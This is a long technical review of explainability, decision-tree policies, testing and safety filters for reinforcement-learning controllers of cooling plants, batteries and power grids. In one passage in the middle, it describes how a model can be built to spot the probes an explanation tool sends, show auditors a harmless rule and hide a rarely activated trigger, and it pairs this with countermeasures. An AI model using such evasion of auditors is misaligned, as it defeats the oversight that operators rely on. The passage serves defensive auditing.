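Explaining a single decision can reveal more than averaging over many. When the tank was at minimum pressure and the demand forecast was zero, the low pressure raised the network's output by 5.55 units and the forecast lowered it by 5.24. The compressor levels made small contributions, and the output ended slightly below average. When the forecast was 50%, the output was 4.17 units above average. Bezold and colleagues treat the low-pressure response as evidence that the network had learned to restore safe conditions. Based on these figures,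 a faulty or forged forecast of zero might cancel nearly all of that response, which would be worth testing before installing the controller.

*Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Strategy Optimization* (Stobert, Lademann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that controls a simulation of a real cooling plant in the metal industry. The plant has two chillers, six cooling towers and two heat exchangers, and is closer to the systems that Google and Trane worked on. Every two minutes, the network reads 36 inputs and sets 13 outputs. It cut energy costs by 29% in the simulated year it trained on and by 15.7% in the following year.

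Stobert and colleagues used SHAP to explain the network's decisions on one hot September day, focusing on when it switched on one chiller. Hot water returning from the factory's machines made the network less likely to switch the chiller on, which looks backwards. They found that this effect depended on the temperature of the water coming from the cooling towers to the heat exchanger. When the returning water was hot and the tower water was cool, the heat exchanger could remove heat without a chiller. The researchers conclude that the network had learned to use this "free cooling" first.

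The explanation makes physical sense, but it was developed after the SHAP results were known and was not tested separately. The chiller supplies a different water circuit from the one whose temperature mattered most, so the network may partly have learned a coincidence in the simulator. An engineer could test this by holding the chilled-water circuit constant, varying the two temperatures and checking whether the chiller switches when the explanation predicts.

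Weather and electricity prices had very little influence. Stobert and colleagues take this to mean that the plant's internal temperatures matter more than outside conditions. But the weather also affects the temperature of the tower water, so the network may have had most of the weather information through that reading. One day also covers only a small part of the year's weather. The researchers suggest retraining the network with fewer inputs, which would show whether it can do without the weather readings.

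### Batteries, buildings and power grids

In *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed inputs from their agents and retrained them. The agents charged and discharged a battery in an office building with solar panels, using data recorded at a German research campus in summer 2024. The researchers reject SHAP for reinforcement learning, arguing that its attributions are unstable because an agent's decisions depend on sequences of states and actions. They report no experiment showing this instability.

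The table gives the reward on test data, which the paper expresses as profit in euros relative to the existing controller. PPO and A2C are the training algorithms also used in the attack experiments.

| Input removed before training | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 568 | 223 |
| Battery charge | −294 | −368 |
| Electricity price | 31 | 310 |
| Humidity | 33 | 342 |
| Current demand | 591 | 436 |
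| Demand forecast | 430 | −9,237 |

An agent that cannot see how full its battery is performs badly, as expected. The other results are harder to believe. The task largely consists of buying cheap electricity and using it later, yet humidity appears to be as valuable to A2C as the electricity price, and PPO earns more without either. Butt and colleagues conclude that price is a key input for both algorithms. Another explanation is that training is erratic, so each retrained agent's performance depends partly on luck. The table gives one figure for each case, with no spread across repeated runs, and this is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

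Retraining without an input, such as a price reading, also produces a different agent. It therefore measures whether the input helps an agent learn, but an auditor wants to know how the existing agent used it.

Butt and colleagues then fitted a decision tree, up to five levels deep, to the best agent's actions. The tree is easy to follow. For example, it discharges the battery when it is more than 90% full. They judged its rules sensible from what they know about energy trading. They also ran a more useful test by letting the tree control the battery. The tree earned 29, compared with 568 for the agent. Part of the gap may come from simplifying a range of charging currents to "charge", "idle" and "discharge". Even so, about 95% of the agent's gain came from behaviour that the tree does not reproduce, so an operator who read the tree would have a plausible account of the agent that missed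 most of what made it profitable.

Simple descriptions have worked better for some heating and cooling controllers. Stieger (2025), in *Rule Extraction and Feature Attribution*, cut the number of sensors a controller needed by more than 70%, and the reduced model still behaved much like the original. This is a stronger test than comparing a ranking with intuition, because removing a sensor that was wrongly ranked as unimportant would probably have changed the controller's behaviour. *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently* (2025) reports that simplified policies lost little performance even when they grouped time into blocks of up to eight hours. Buildings warm and cool slowly, which may make their controllers easier to summarise than a battery trader.

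Emergencies on a power grid leave much less time. In *Explainable AI in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Emergency Control*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used Deep-SHAP, a faster approximation of SHAP for neural networks, to explain an agent that responds to grid emergencies. They trained the agent in a power-system simulation, according to *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (2022).

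*Data-driven active corrective control in power systems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives more detail about a similar agent, which shifts output between generators when a line is overloaded. The agent has 153 possible actions and runs on a simulated grid with 36 substations. In one example, line 25 was overloaded and its reading had the largest influence on the agent's choice. In another, the most influential readings included those from an overloaded line, a line at 97% of its limit and a generator already at full output.

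Li and colleagues compared these rankings with the state of the grid and found a reassuring match. But the agent's reward penalises overloads, so almost any competent agent would respond to overloaded lines, which dispatchers can already see on their screens. A more demanding test would be to change the reading for line 25 and check whether the agent picks a different action.

The paper's main result is a faster version of SHAP. Ordinary SHAP took 11,592 seconds, or more than three hours, on an agent that acts every five minutes. The faster version took 23 seconds because it explained only the chosen action instead of all 153 and used 50 background states instead of 300. It also raised the share of fault states in the sample from 12% to 72%. That is reasonable for a tool meant for emergencies, but it changes the baseline, so the faster version compares each action with a grid that is usually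 in a fault state.

On average, the fast version picked about four of the same top five inputs as ordinary SHAP, but in the worst of 100 cases it picked only two. A dispatcher would not know whether a given explanation was one of the poor matches. Agreement also shows only that the fast version reproduces ordinary SHAP well, which may itself be misleading.

### How explanations can mislead

*The Essential Role for Explainable AI (XAI) in AI/ML* (Tirupati and Fu, 2025), a set of slides from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, lists four principles from the US standards institute NIST. A system should give explanations, people should be able to understand them, the explanations should reflect how the system reached its decision, and the system should detect when it lacks the knowledge to give a reliable result. Charts make it easy to satisfy the first two principles and overlook the other two. SHAP,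 for example, will produce an equally tidy chart for an ordinary afternoon and for conditions that were absent from the network's training data.

Sensor readings that rise and fall together cause one of the best-known problems. Suppose the servers in the invented plant are busy only on hot days, so the training data contain only 50% load at 20°C and 80% load at 30°C. A Shapley calculation that combines readings independently also needs the network's output at 80% load and 20°C, and at 50% load and 30°C. The network was never trained on those combinations, so it might set the chiller to 0% in the first case and 100% in the second. The calculation would then attribute −32 points to load and +68 to temperature. An engineer would conclude that busier servers make the controller cool less, although it has always cooled more when the servers were busier.

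Engineers can avoid impossible combinations of readings by filling in missing readings only with values that occur alongside the known ones. Knowing the load would then be enough to know the temperature, so the two would share the credit equally, even if the network ignored load altogether. The equal split would hide this from an auditor, who needs to know it. Treating closely related sensors as one input is often simpler. An engineer might use realistic combinations to understand normal operation and impossible ones to look for security weaknesses, because an attacker who forges one thermometer's readings creates an impossible combination.

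Most of these methods also explain one step at a time, but plants respond slowly. The battery agent charged at night so that the building would buy less from the grid in the morning, and a list of that night's most influential readings would not include the saving expected hours later. In the metal plant, two of the three inputs that most influenced the chiller were the position of a heat-exchanger valve and whether a cooling tower was running. The network controls both, so its earlier decisions partly explain its decision about the chiller.

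Bezold and colleagues partly address this by calculating SHAP values at each step as demand or pressure rises and falls. Their charts show how the influences change over time, but each value still explains a single action. Their network can also carry information forward from earlier steps, but the SHAP values cover only the current readings and leave out the influence of that memory. Reward splitting is a better remedy where engineers can train the predictors. If the plant has a good simulator, engineers can also rerun the afternoon with a different action and compare the temperatures. The comparison is only as accurate as the simulator, but operators can understand it without knowing about Shapley values.

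A surrogate can agree with the network almost all the time and still fail in emergencies. A three-day heatwave contains about 0.8% of the decisions a controller makes in a year, so a surrogate could be wrong for the whole heatwave and still agree with the network more than 99% of the time. Engineers can reduce this risk by including more rare states when they fit the surrogate, and by reporting agreement separately for heatwaves, equipment failures and other emergencies. Stieger's surrogates attach a level of certainty to their results, which could warn a reader when a rule is based on few examples. These measures don't help with an emergency that is missing from both the data and the simulator.

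Someone may also design a controller to mislead its auditors. SHAP and similar methods query a model with unrealistic combinations of readings, and published attacks exploit this. The attacker builds a model that detects such combinations and applies a harmless rule to them, while applying a different rule to real data. The explanation then describes mostly the harmless rule. These methods may also miss a hidden trigger simply because it rarely activates. A trigger that activates once in a million random states will hardly affect a ranking averaged over many states, even if a few queries set it off.

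An auditor can make this kind of deception harder by building the background sample from the plant's own records, keeping it secret from the supplier and running the explanation tool independently. Perturbation tests on recorded states also help, because small changes to real readings are harder to recognise as a test. These precautions cannot rule out hidden behaviour in a network.

When a sensor reading is falsified, an explanation can describe the controller accurately and still give the wrong picture of the plant. With a forged reading of 20°C at 80% load, the Shapley values against the mildest case are 18 points for load and zero for temperature. On a hot afternoon, an operator who notices that temperature has contributed nothing may check the thermometer. An accurate explanation of a wrong action could therefore help people find the attack, provided they look at it and know what to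 expect. According to *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), researchers have already used explanation methods to make the detection of false data in power systems more transparent and to help locate attacks.

The same paper notes that researchers often treat inputs with high scores as critical, since changing them can alter the output a great deal. A ranking is therefore a reasonable first guide to which sensors need protection, but a poor final one, because an average score can hide a sharp drop in output over a small range of inputs. In the earlier example, the network's output drops from 76% to 45% after a change of 5 points in load and 1°C, yet this might barely affect either sensor's average score. Simulated attacks, like those Tjhay and colleagues used to map vulnerable readings, test for such drops directly.

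### Whether operators decide better

The studies above often say that explanations increase trust. Li and colleagues write that their explanations improve operators' trust in the agent and acceptance of it, and Stobert and colleagues make a similar argument for industrial cooling. Neither study tested its explanations with operators. Butt and colleagues say that human evaluation was outside the scope of their work, and Bezold and colleagues assessed their explanations themselves. These experiments therefore provide some evidence about what the controllers respond to, but none about whether explanations would help operators catch more mistakes.

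Operators can trust an AI too much. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, describes a dispatcher who relies too heavily on an AI's advice in an emergency and neglects manual steps that would have relieved a congested line, which could lead to cascading failures. The paper argues that simple explanations are often inadequate because users have to trust them blindly. Its co-authors include staff at European grid and railway operators, and it presents this as a professional judgement, not an experimental result.

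Researchers should measure more than trust or overall accuracy. For example, an AI could make 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 are dangerous.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 80 of 90 | 88 of 90 |
| Dangerous recommendations accepted | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Correct decisions overall | 86 of 100 | 89 of 100 |

With explanations, operators accept more recommendations and make more correct decisions overall, but they also accept more than twice as many dangerous recommendations. Measuring only operators' reported trust, or only the number of correct decisions, would make the explanations look successful.

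A useful experiment would put trained operators in a simulator with unexpected sensor faults and bad recommendations, and give explanations to only some of them. It would measure how many dangerous actions each group accepted and how long they took. Another group should get no explanations but have a second, independent thermometer, which may be a cheaper way to catch the same mistakes.

An explanation can also help a dispatcher only if it arrives before the last time to decide, which Mussi and colleagues define as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect in ten minutes and shifting generation takes six, the dispatcher has four minutes to decide. Li and colleagues' 23-second method would leave time to read the result, but an explanation that took three hours would be useful only to investigators afterwards.

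Mussi and colleagues propose tools that let operators learn an AI's abilities and limits by exploring its behaviour, instead of receiving a finished explanation. In a cooling plant, an operator could enter a different temperature and see what the controller would do. This is input perturbation in which the operator chooses the inputs. It could be especially useful in operator training, when nobody has to decide within four minutes. Operators who had tried a hundred such changes on quiet days might recognise a strange response during a heatwave, though researchers would need to test that too.

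## Controllers trained as readable decision trees

An explanation made after training can be wrong without anyone noticing, because the neural network still chooses the actions. Some researchers avoid this problem by using a readable model as the controller. The tree that Butt and colleagues fitted to their battery agent was meant to describe the agent, and it earned very little when they let it run the battery. A tree built as the controller has to perform well itself, but it lets engineers read the rules that run the equipment.

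Each decision node in an ordinary tree compares one reading with a threshold and sends the case left or right. The path ends at a leaf, which holds the action.

### Copied trees and directly trained trees

The usual way to get such a tree is to copy it from a network, which is called policy distillation. Researchers train the network (the teacher) by RL, record what it does in many states, and fit a tree to the record. A tree that makes a small mistake may drift into states the teacher never visited, for which it has no training data. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, which repeatedly runs the current tree, has the teacher label the states it reaches, and fits a new tree to all the data. VIPER also uses the teacher's estimates of how much each action is worth. It was designed to produce policies that a computer could verify. *Optimal Decision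 Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees do not give the best performance for their size.

A tree copied from another controller is trained to match that controller's commands, which is not the same as controlling the plant well. *Rule extraction from deep reinforcement learning controller and comparative analysis with ASHRAE* (Razzano, Brandi and colleagues, 2025) reviews an earlier study in which rules copied from an MPC controller for smart windows matched its commands only 60–65% of the time but performed within about 1% of it, so most of the disagreements must have had little effect on performance.

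The alternative is to train the tree directly by RL, so that it learns from the results of its own actions. This is difficult with ordinary trees because moving a threshold slightly usually changes no actions, so the gradient doesn't show which way to move it.

### Soft splits and hard rules

A differentiable, or soft, decision tree gets round this by replacing each yes-or-no split with a probability. A node with readings x sends the case left with probability

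p = σ(α(w·x + b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

and right with probability 1 − p. The weights w set how much each reading counts, b sets the position of the split, and α sets its sharpness. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the weight of the leaf at its end, and the tree's output is the weighted average of its leaves. Now every small change to a weight changes the output a little, so gradient descent works as it does for a network.

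A soft tree is hard to read because every node mixes all the readings and every leaf contributes to every action. Researchers therefore harden it after training, so that each node keeps only the reading with the largest weight and sends each case down one branch.

Suppose a soft tree with a single split runs the invented cooling plant. L rises from 0 at 50% load to 1 at 80%, and T rises from 0 at 20°C to 1 at 30°C. One leaf outputs 76% and the other 40%, and the probability of the 76% leaf is σ(4L + 3T − 3.6). Hardening keeps only the input with the larger weight, which is load, and discards temperature. The remaining rule is 4L > 3.6, so the plant runs at 76% when load is above 77% and at 40% otherwise.

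| Conditions | Output needed | Soft tree | Hardened tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% load, 20°C | 40% | 41% | 40% |
| 50% load, 30°C | 50% | 53% | 40% |
| 75% load, 30°C | 72% | 74% | 40% |
| 80% load, 20°C | 58% | 62% | 76% |
| 80% load, 30°C | 76% | 75% | 76% |

The soft tree is never off by more than 4 points, but the hardened one gives barely half the cooling needed at 75% load on a hot day. A hard tree with three splits could match all four entries in the plant's original table exactly, so the error comes from converting a tree that had learned to rely on blending the outputs of its leaves.

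The losses can be just as large in experiments. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, tested soft trees on standard control tasks. Hardening cut the score for balancing a pole from a perfect 500 to 128, and the score for swinging up a pendulum from −310 to −1,343. Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026), in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, tried a gentler conversion that kept the mixed splits and followed the most likely path. Their three-level soft tree reproduced 56% of the variation in its teacher's actions before conversion and 27% after, compared with 45% for an ordinary tree of the same depth.

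Marton and colleagues avoid the conversion by training a tree that makes only yes-or-no decisions. They round each p to 0 or 1 when calculating the tree's output, and ignore the rounding only when computing the gradient. This tree scored 500 on the pole and −323 on the pendulum, but on a simulated moon landing it scored −57 against 241 for a neural network. Marton and colleagues think trees suit tasks with distinct categories better than physical systems, which is a reason for caution about using them to control cooling plants.

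### From a home battery to a heat pump

Gokhale, Karimi Madahi and colleagues (2024), in *Distill2Explain*, were among the first to copy an energy controller into a differentiable tree. The original controller, called the teacher, was a neural network that ran a home battery simulated with demand and solar data from a real Belgian house. Every hour it chose one of five charging or discharging levels based on the price, the battery's charge, the household's demand and the solar output. The tree learned to match the teacher's estimates for all five actions, which carry more information than its final choice.

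The trees had two or three levels. A hardened two-level tree has 10 numbers (three readings, three thresholds and four actions), while the network had about 4,800. The trees cost about 5% more to run than the network and performed 20–25% better than a standard battery rule. That rule is designed to use as much of the house's own solar power as possible, so it is a weak baseline when prices change every hour. Training was also unreliable. With a simple two-level price, two of the five runs at each tree size did noticeably worse than the rest.

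Gokhale, Claessens and Develder (2024), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning-based Home Energy Management Systems using Differentiable Decision Trees*, trained similar trees directly by RL. The average daily cost was €3.47 with two-level trees and €3.02 with three-level trees, compared with €3.34 for a neural network and €4.70 for the battery rule. The three-level tree's advantage over the network is surprising and, with five runs of each, may be due to luck in training. Some trees had thresholds that made a leaf unreachable, a fault that is easy to see in trees this small.

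Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control Through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees*, tried to fix the unstable training and rapid growth of deeper trees. A full tree roughly doubles in size with each extra level, even where the teacher's behaviour is simple. Training every node at once also means a change near the top can disrupt everything below it. The heat-pump maker Daikin funded the work.

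Their method grows the tree one node at a time:

1. Train the top node on all the data, then divide the data between its two branches.
2. Measure how far each leaf's action preferences are from the teacher's.
3. Turn the worst leaf into a new decision node, and train it only on the data that reach it.
4. Repeat until the tree has the permitted number of nodes.

The resulting tree is asymmetric. A full tree with seven decision nodes has three levels on every branch, whereas an asymmetric one can handle warm afternoons with one comparison and use the other six nodes for cold mornings. Nodes near the top stay fixed once trained, which keeps training steady but prevents the method from improving a poor first split later.

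Van Puyvelde and colleagues tested decision-tree controllers on a simulated house. The controller read the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the lower comfort limit, and chose one of five heat-pump power levels. The teacher and the trees trained on two months of data and ran for 14 further days. The researchers compared asymmetric trees with full trees of 3, 7, 15 and 31 decision nodes, and with the teacher. Given enough nodes, the asymmetric trees came closer to the teacher's average daily reward than full trees of the same size, and they needed fewer nodes to approach its performance.

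The tree's effects on electricity cost and comfort are less clear because the paper reports only the combined reward, −(discomfort + 100 × electricity cost). A tree could match the teacher's score with a lower bill and a colder house. The comparison also did not include an ordinary thermostat, so the results do not show whether a household would benefit from the tree. The researchers assumed that a tree with fewer nodes is easier to understand, but did not test this with people.

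### Larger buildings, a wind farm and a small grid

The strongest results for cooling come from somewhat larger systems. Razzano and colleagues used three trees to copy a network that ran the central air-handling unit of a simulated multi-zone building. The trees controlled the water temperature, the chiller valve and the damper that lets in outdoor air, while the air supply to each zone stayed under conventional control. The trees used 3% more electricity than the network. Two standard control sequences from the engineering society ASHRAE used more energy than the trees and controlled the indoor temperature less well. An office-cooling study in *Proceedings of the 2021 Winter Simulation Conference* found a similarly small gap of 2.8% in energy savings between a network and rules taken from it.

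Bruninx and colleagues found a larger gap at a 370 MW Belgian wind farm. Their controllers adjusted the farm's output to help balance the grid and reduce the farm's charges for forecast errors. They tested the controllers on six months of recorded data, using a simulator that calculated how each one would have changed the price.

| Controller | Cut in imbalance costs |
|---|---|
| Price-threshold rule | 54% |
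| Two-level tree | 62% |
| Three-level tree | 77% |
| Additive model, edited by experts | 82% |
| Additive model, all effects | 89% |
| Neural network (the teacher) | 93% |

The additive models are a different kind of interpretable policy. They sum the effects of each input, shown as a curve, and of each important pair of inputs, shown as a heat map. This suits a setpoint that varies smoothly, whereas a three-level tree can output only eight values.

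In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a decision tree to copy a neural network on a simulated power grid with 14 substations and 20 lines, and the tree outperformed its teacher. They recorded the teacher's actions only when some line was above 85% of its limit, so that the tree did not use up leaves on quiet periods. The tree completed 59 of 100 three-week test episodes, compared with 37 for the teacher and 3 for doing nothing. But the teacher was only partly trained and sometimes chose actions at random, while the tree always picked the same action in the same state, so a better teacher might well have beaten the tree.

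This tree had 100 leaves and 18 levels, but one leaf handled about 90% of the recorded cases with the same action, a change to substation 8. The tree relied mainly on how the substations were connected, whereas the neural network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded. In one episode that the tree completed, it briefly pushed a line more than 20% over its limit. How little the tree uses line loading is a concern, because the same connections can be safe on a mild night and dangerous at peak demand.

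### What engineers can do with a small tree

Reading every rule in a decision tree can reveal a fault before a test does. Marton and colleagues trained a tree to cross a small grid world, avoid lava and reach a goal. It succeeded every time, but its rules showed that it had learned only to follow the wall and avoid lava. It got stuck when the researchers moved the goal and the lava. Neural networks failed in the same way, but nobody could have seen this by looking at their weights. A cooling controller could similarly learn to expect a low load on Sundays, and work well until someone schedules a large computing job for a Sunday.

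A computer can also check every leaf of a tree, because the comparisons on the path to a leaf define the full range of conditions in which it applies. In *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, An, Ding and Du (2024) checked trees that chose heating and cooling setpoints in a simulated five-zone building. The setpoint had to be above a zone's current temperature when the zone was too cold, and below it when the zone was too warm. The tree for Pittsburgh passed, but the one for Tucson had 88 faulty leaves, all for cold conditions. The researchers replaced the setpoints in those leaves with the middle of the comfort range.

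This check guarantees the direction of the command but not the resulting temperature. An and colleagues could only estimate from samples that comfortable zones would stay comfortable about 95% of the time in both cities. That estimate depends on a learned model of the building.

Engineers can edit one branch of a decision tree and know that the controller's other actions are unchanged. Suppose engineers at the invented plant require at least 74% output whenever the load is above 70% and the temperature is above 28°C. The hardened tree breaks this limit between 70% and 77% load. They can fix this by adding a branch for those conditions, whereas retraining a neural network to fix the same fault could change its behaviour anywhere.

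Hard thresholds create their own security problem. At 80% load and 30°C, an attacker who changes the load reading to 76% cuts the hardened tree's output from 76% to 40%. A controller that interpolates smoothly would drop only to about 73%. Engineers would have to smooth the jump or require a second load measurement near the threshold before the tree is safer than the network it replaced.

### Where readability ends

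An and colleagues checked trees with 1,199 and 3,291 nodes for one building of 463 m². A computer can verify a tree of that size in full, but no engineer will notice something odd in it from a casual read. Someone who read only the top few levels could understand the main pattern and still miss a dangerous exception at the bottom.

Several small trees can also be hard to understand together. If three trees like those of Razzano and colleagues had ten leaves each, they could produce up to 1,000 combinations of water temperature, valve position and damper position. Each tree might look sensible on its own, while some combinations wasted energy or left a room too warm.

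A readable tree may still depend on forecasts from a model that is hard to interpret. The battery agents that Butt and colleagues trained received price and demand forecasts from a neural network, and the wind-farm controllers used a learned forecast of the grid's imbalance. If a tree sets the chiller to 40% because the forecast load is below 77%, the rule is clear but doesn't explain why the forecast was that low. Including past readings also gives the tree many nearly identical inputs to choose from. Fifty sensors read every five minutes for an hour produce 600 inputs. The tree may choose almost arbitrarily between two thermometers with similar readings, which matters only when one of them drifts.

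A readable rule may still make no sense. The full additive model for the wind farm raised the power setpoint when the farm had already produced more than planned. This was reasonable if the surplus resulted from the controller's own decision, but if it came from a forecast error, the rule would add to the error regardless of what the grid needed. Bruninx and colleagues used domain knowledge to replace the rule. Their edited models saved less money than the full model, a difference they describe as the price of interpretability.

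### Many chillers and thousands of lines

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) describes one of the few tests on real equipment, in which a decision tree, an RL controller, MPC and fixed rules each managed a home battery and an emulated car charger. The test shows that a tree can run outside a simulator, but controlling a home battery involves only one main decision, and mistakes have minor consequences.

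A chiller plant's controller has to set how many chillers run, which modes the pumps use, and what temperatures and pressures to hold (*Data Center Chiller Plant Optimization via Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Differentiable Predictive Control*, 2026). Six chillers alone have 64 on/off combinations. The air-handling results are encouraging because they involve several linked settings. Plants already run on written rules, so staff would know how to use a tree. A reasonable next step would be to repeat the Trane trial with a small tree as a third controller and measure how much of the 9–13% saving it keeps.

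Decision trees are much harder to keep readable for large grids. A tree needs at least one leaf for each different response, so if each of 3,000 possible line failures needed its own response, the tree would need at least 3,000 leaves. If the tree were balanced, a dispatcher could still follow any single decision in at most 12 comparisons, and an auditor could retrace it afterwards, but nobody could review the whole policy by reading it. Giving each substation its own small tree would make the individual trees readable, but power flows connect the substations, so engineers would still have to test whether trees that are safe individually remain safe when used together.

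## Testing and limiting a controller without explaining it

Large decision trees, like neural networks, are too complex for anyone to review in full. Some engineers think this matters less than it seems. They would test how a controller behaves, restrict what it can do, and keep a simpler controller ready to take over.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues for separating a controller's capability from its authority in systems such as drones and self-driving cars. The learned controller proposes actions, but it keeps control of the equipment only while independent checks find that safe, so nobody has to prove that the network itself is correct. A fuse similarly protects a house from a faulty appliance even if nobody knows what is wrong with the appliance.

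Car makers already have a similar standard, ISO 21448. According to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), it emphasises defining the conditions a system is meant for, detecting when the system has left them, and then triggering a safe fallback.

### Tests without an answer key

An ordinary software test compares a program's output with the right answer. Nobody knows the best setpoint for a cooling plant with 50 sensor readings, so there is no right answer to compare with. Metamorphic testing instead changes the input in a way that should have either no effect or a known effect on the output, then checks that the output responds as expected.

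*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) illustrates the idea with factorials. A program's answer for 11! should be 11 times its answer for 10!, and a tester can check this without knowing the correct value of either. The paper adapts the method to RL agents by relating pairs of states to pairs of actions.

For the invented cooling plant, an engineer could list the same sensors in a different order and check that the output stays at 76%. The engineer could also raise the outdoor temperature by 3°C at the same load and check that the output does not fall. Luo and colleagues used similar tests on the Trane models.

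A controller whose output is stuck at 76% would pass both tests on the invented plant. Some tests must therefore require the output to change, and engineers still need to measure ordinary performance.

### An audit of power-flow models

In *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, Peng and Nair (November 2026) applied the method to neural networks that approximate AC optimal power flow, a standard calculation for finding the cheapest generator outputs that satisfy the grid's physics and operating limits. A fast approximation could replace the usual optimiser or give it a starting point. These networks are not controllers, but an operator or controller could act on their results.

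The audit used 13 transformations that leave the grid physically unchanged. Eight alter only how the data describe it, for example by renumbering the buses (the grid's connection points), reversing the recorded direction of a line, or measuring voltage angles from a different bus. The other five change how components are represented, for example by splitting a generator into two halves, recording a fixed load as a generator with negative output, or adding a load of zero.

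After undoing any relabelling, Peng and Nair compared the two answers:

Δ = max over c of (average difference in c) ÷ 10⁻⁶

Here c is one of four outputs: voltage magnitude, voltage angle, active power or reactive power. A model fails a test if Δ is above 1.

The tests covered 17 configurations. Two were trained models with published weights, Microsoft's GridSFM-Open and Argonne National Laboratory's LUMINA-2M, and the other 15 were untrained networks that isolated particular design choices. Every configuration failed at least six of the 13 tests, and adding a load of zero changed the output of all 17. The threshold is strict, but every configuration still failed at least four tests under a threshold 1,000 times looser.

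Reordering the rows of a data table changed the generation cost implied by GridSFM's answer by a median of 23% of the optimiser's cost. GridSFM's answers did not satisfy the grid's physical equations, so this figure measures inconsistency, not money a utility would have lost.

The discrepancies were typically six to seven times larger in the trained models than in untrained copies. This is partly because an untrained network may give nearly the same output for every input, which makes it look consistent.

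Peng and Nair could test a design with only its source code and random weights, but they needed the trained weights to test what a model had learned. They also needed preprocessing details, such as units, column order and the statistics used to scale the inputs. An auditor who guessed these wrongly could mistake a formatting error for a fault in the model.

Using the published code, they also traced much of GridSFM's inconsistency to an indexing bug and three poor choices of input features, all in steps before the neural network. One feature recorded only the direction of the flow on a line, so rounding noise could flip it when the flow was near zero. They have not yet tested a repaired model.

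Testing from outside could have revealed that GridSFM was inconsistent, but finding the bug required access to its code. The bug was in ordinary software that a programmer could read, so finding it did not require explaining how the network produced its outputs. For closed models, Peng and Nair suggest that developers run the tests themselves and publish signed results. A plant owner could ask for the same in a supply contract, preferably with the right to choose some of the test cases.

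Training on transformed data reduced the median discrepancy in all four models tested, by 16–71%, but the median remained hundreds of times above the threshold, and results on some individual tests got worse. Much of the largest improvement in accuracy was due to a difference between software libraries. Without the extra training, that model's average error rose sevenfold when a CPU library computed some of its inputs instead of the GPU library used in training. An operator who moves a controller to new hardware should therefore rerun the old test cases, even if the weights are identical.

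### Limits on each action

The simplest run-time limit is to clip the setpoint to a safe range, as Boitel and Zhang do with their thermostat controller. Anyone can check such a limit, and it needs no model of the building. But the same range applies in all conditions. If engineers restrict the invented plant's chiller to between 40% and 100%, the controller can still choose 40% on a hot, busy afternoon that needs 76%.

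A safety filter, also called a shield, predicts the result of each proposed action under current conditions and blocks or changes any action that would break a limit. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* describes a filter that simulates the grid one step ahead. If a line would be overloaded, the filter searches a short list of alternatives for a safe action that differs from the proposed one in as few controls as possible.

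On a simulated 14-node grid, in runs of up to 200 steps, an RL agent lasted 164 steps on average without the filter and 188 with it. A "random safe" agent, which seems to have chosen random actions behind the same filter, lasted 102. This result suggests that safety depends on the policy's quality, although the paper describes the two as independent. A filter that looks one step ahead can approve a series of individually acceptable actions that leads to a state where no good action remains.

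Engineers also have to decide whether to use the filter during training. In a simulated obstacle course in *CBF-RL* (2025), a policy trained with a filter did much worse when the researchers removed it, probably because the policy had learned to rely on the corrections. If the filter failed in a plant with such a controller, the plant would be left with a controller that had not learned to act safely on its own. In the same simulation, a policy whose training reward also included safety could reach the goal without the filter.

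### A filter for a simulated data hall

An early filter for data-centre cooling dates from 2022. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control*, trained an agent to set the temperature and flow of the air supplied to a simulated hall every 15 minutes. The hall had to stay at or below 32°C. Their simplest filter predicted its temperature from

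T = Tₛ + ρP/(αf)

where Tₛ is the supply-air temperature, P is the servers' power, f is the air flow, ρ is the density of air and α is a constant fitted to past records. The filter then looked for the smallest change to the agent's action a that would keep the hall within its limit:

minimise ½‖a′ − a‖², subject to T(a′) ≤ 32°C

Suppose the agent proposes air at 22°C and the second term adds 12°C, which gives 34°C. The filter could cool the supply air to 20°C, raise the flow by 20% so that the second term falls to 10°C, or make a smaller change to both.

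A better version followed the temperature through the 15 minutes instead of assuming that it had settled. It had five violations in 50 days of learning, about 1% as many as an agent restrained only by penalties for overheating. A third version allowed for the steepest past rise in server power. On recorded loads from a data centre, it had 18 violations, compared with 3,446 for the agent with penalties alone. It used 26% less power than a conventional controller and about 3% more than the agent with penalties alone.

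Wang and colleagues also tried a neural network as the filter's model. When they trained it only on records of safe operation, it was poor at predicting unsafe temperatures, which a filter has to predict. The physical equation also needed only safe records, and it was accurate to within 0.9°C on average. In this case, the controller could stay opaque, but engineers still needed a readable model of the hall for the filter. That model was much smaller than the one they would need to choose every setpoint.

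The simulation used a single temperature for the whole hall. A real hall has hot spots, so a filter that keeps the average below 32°C could still leave one rack well above that limit.

### The Simplex design

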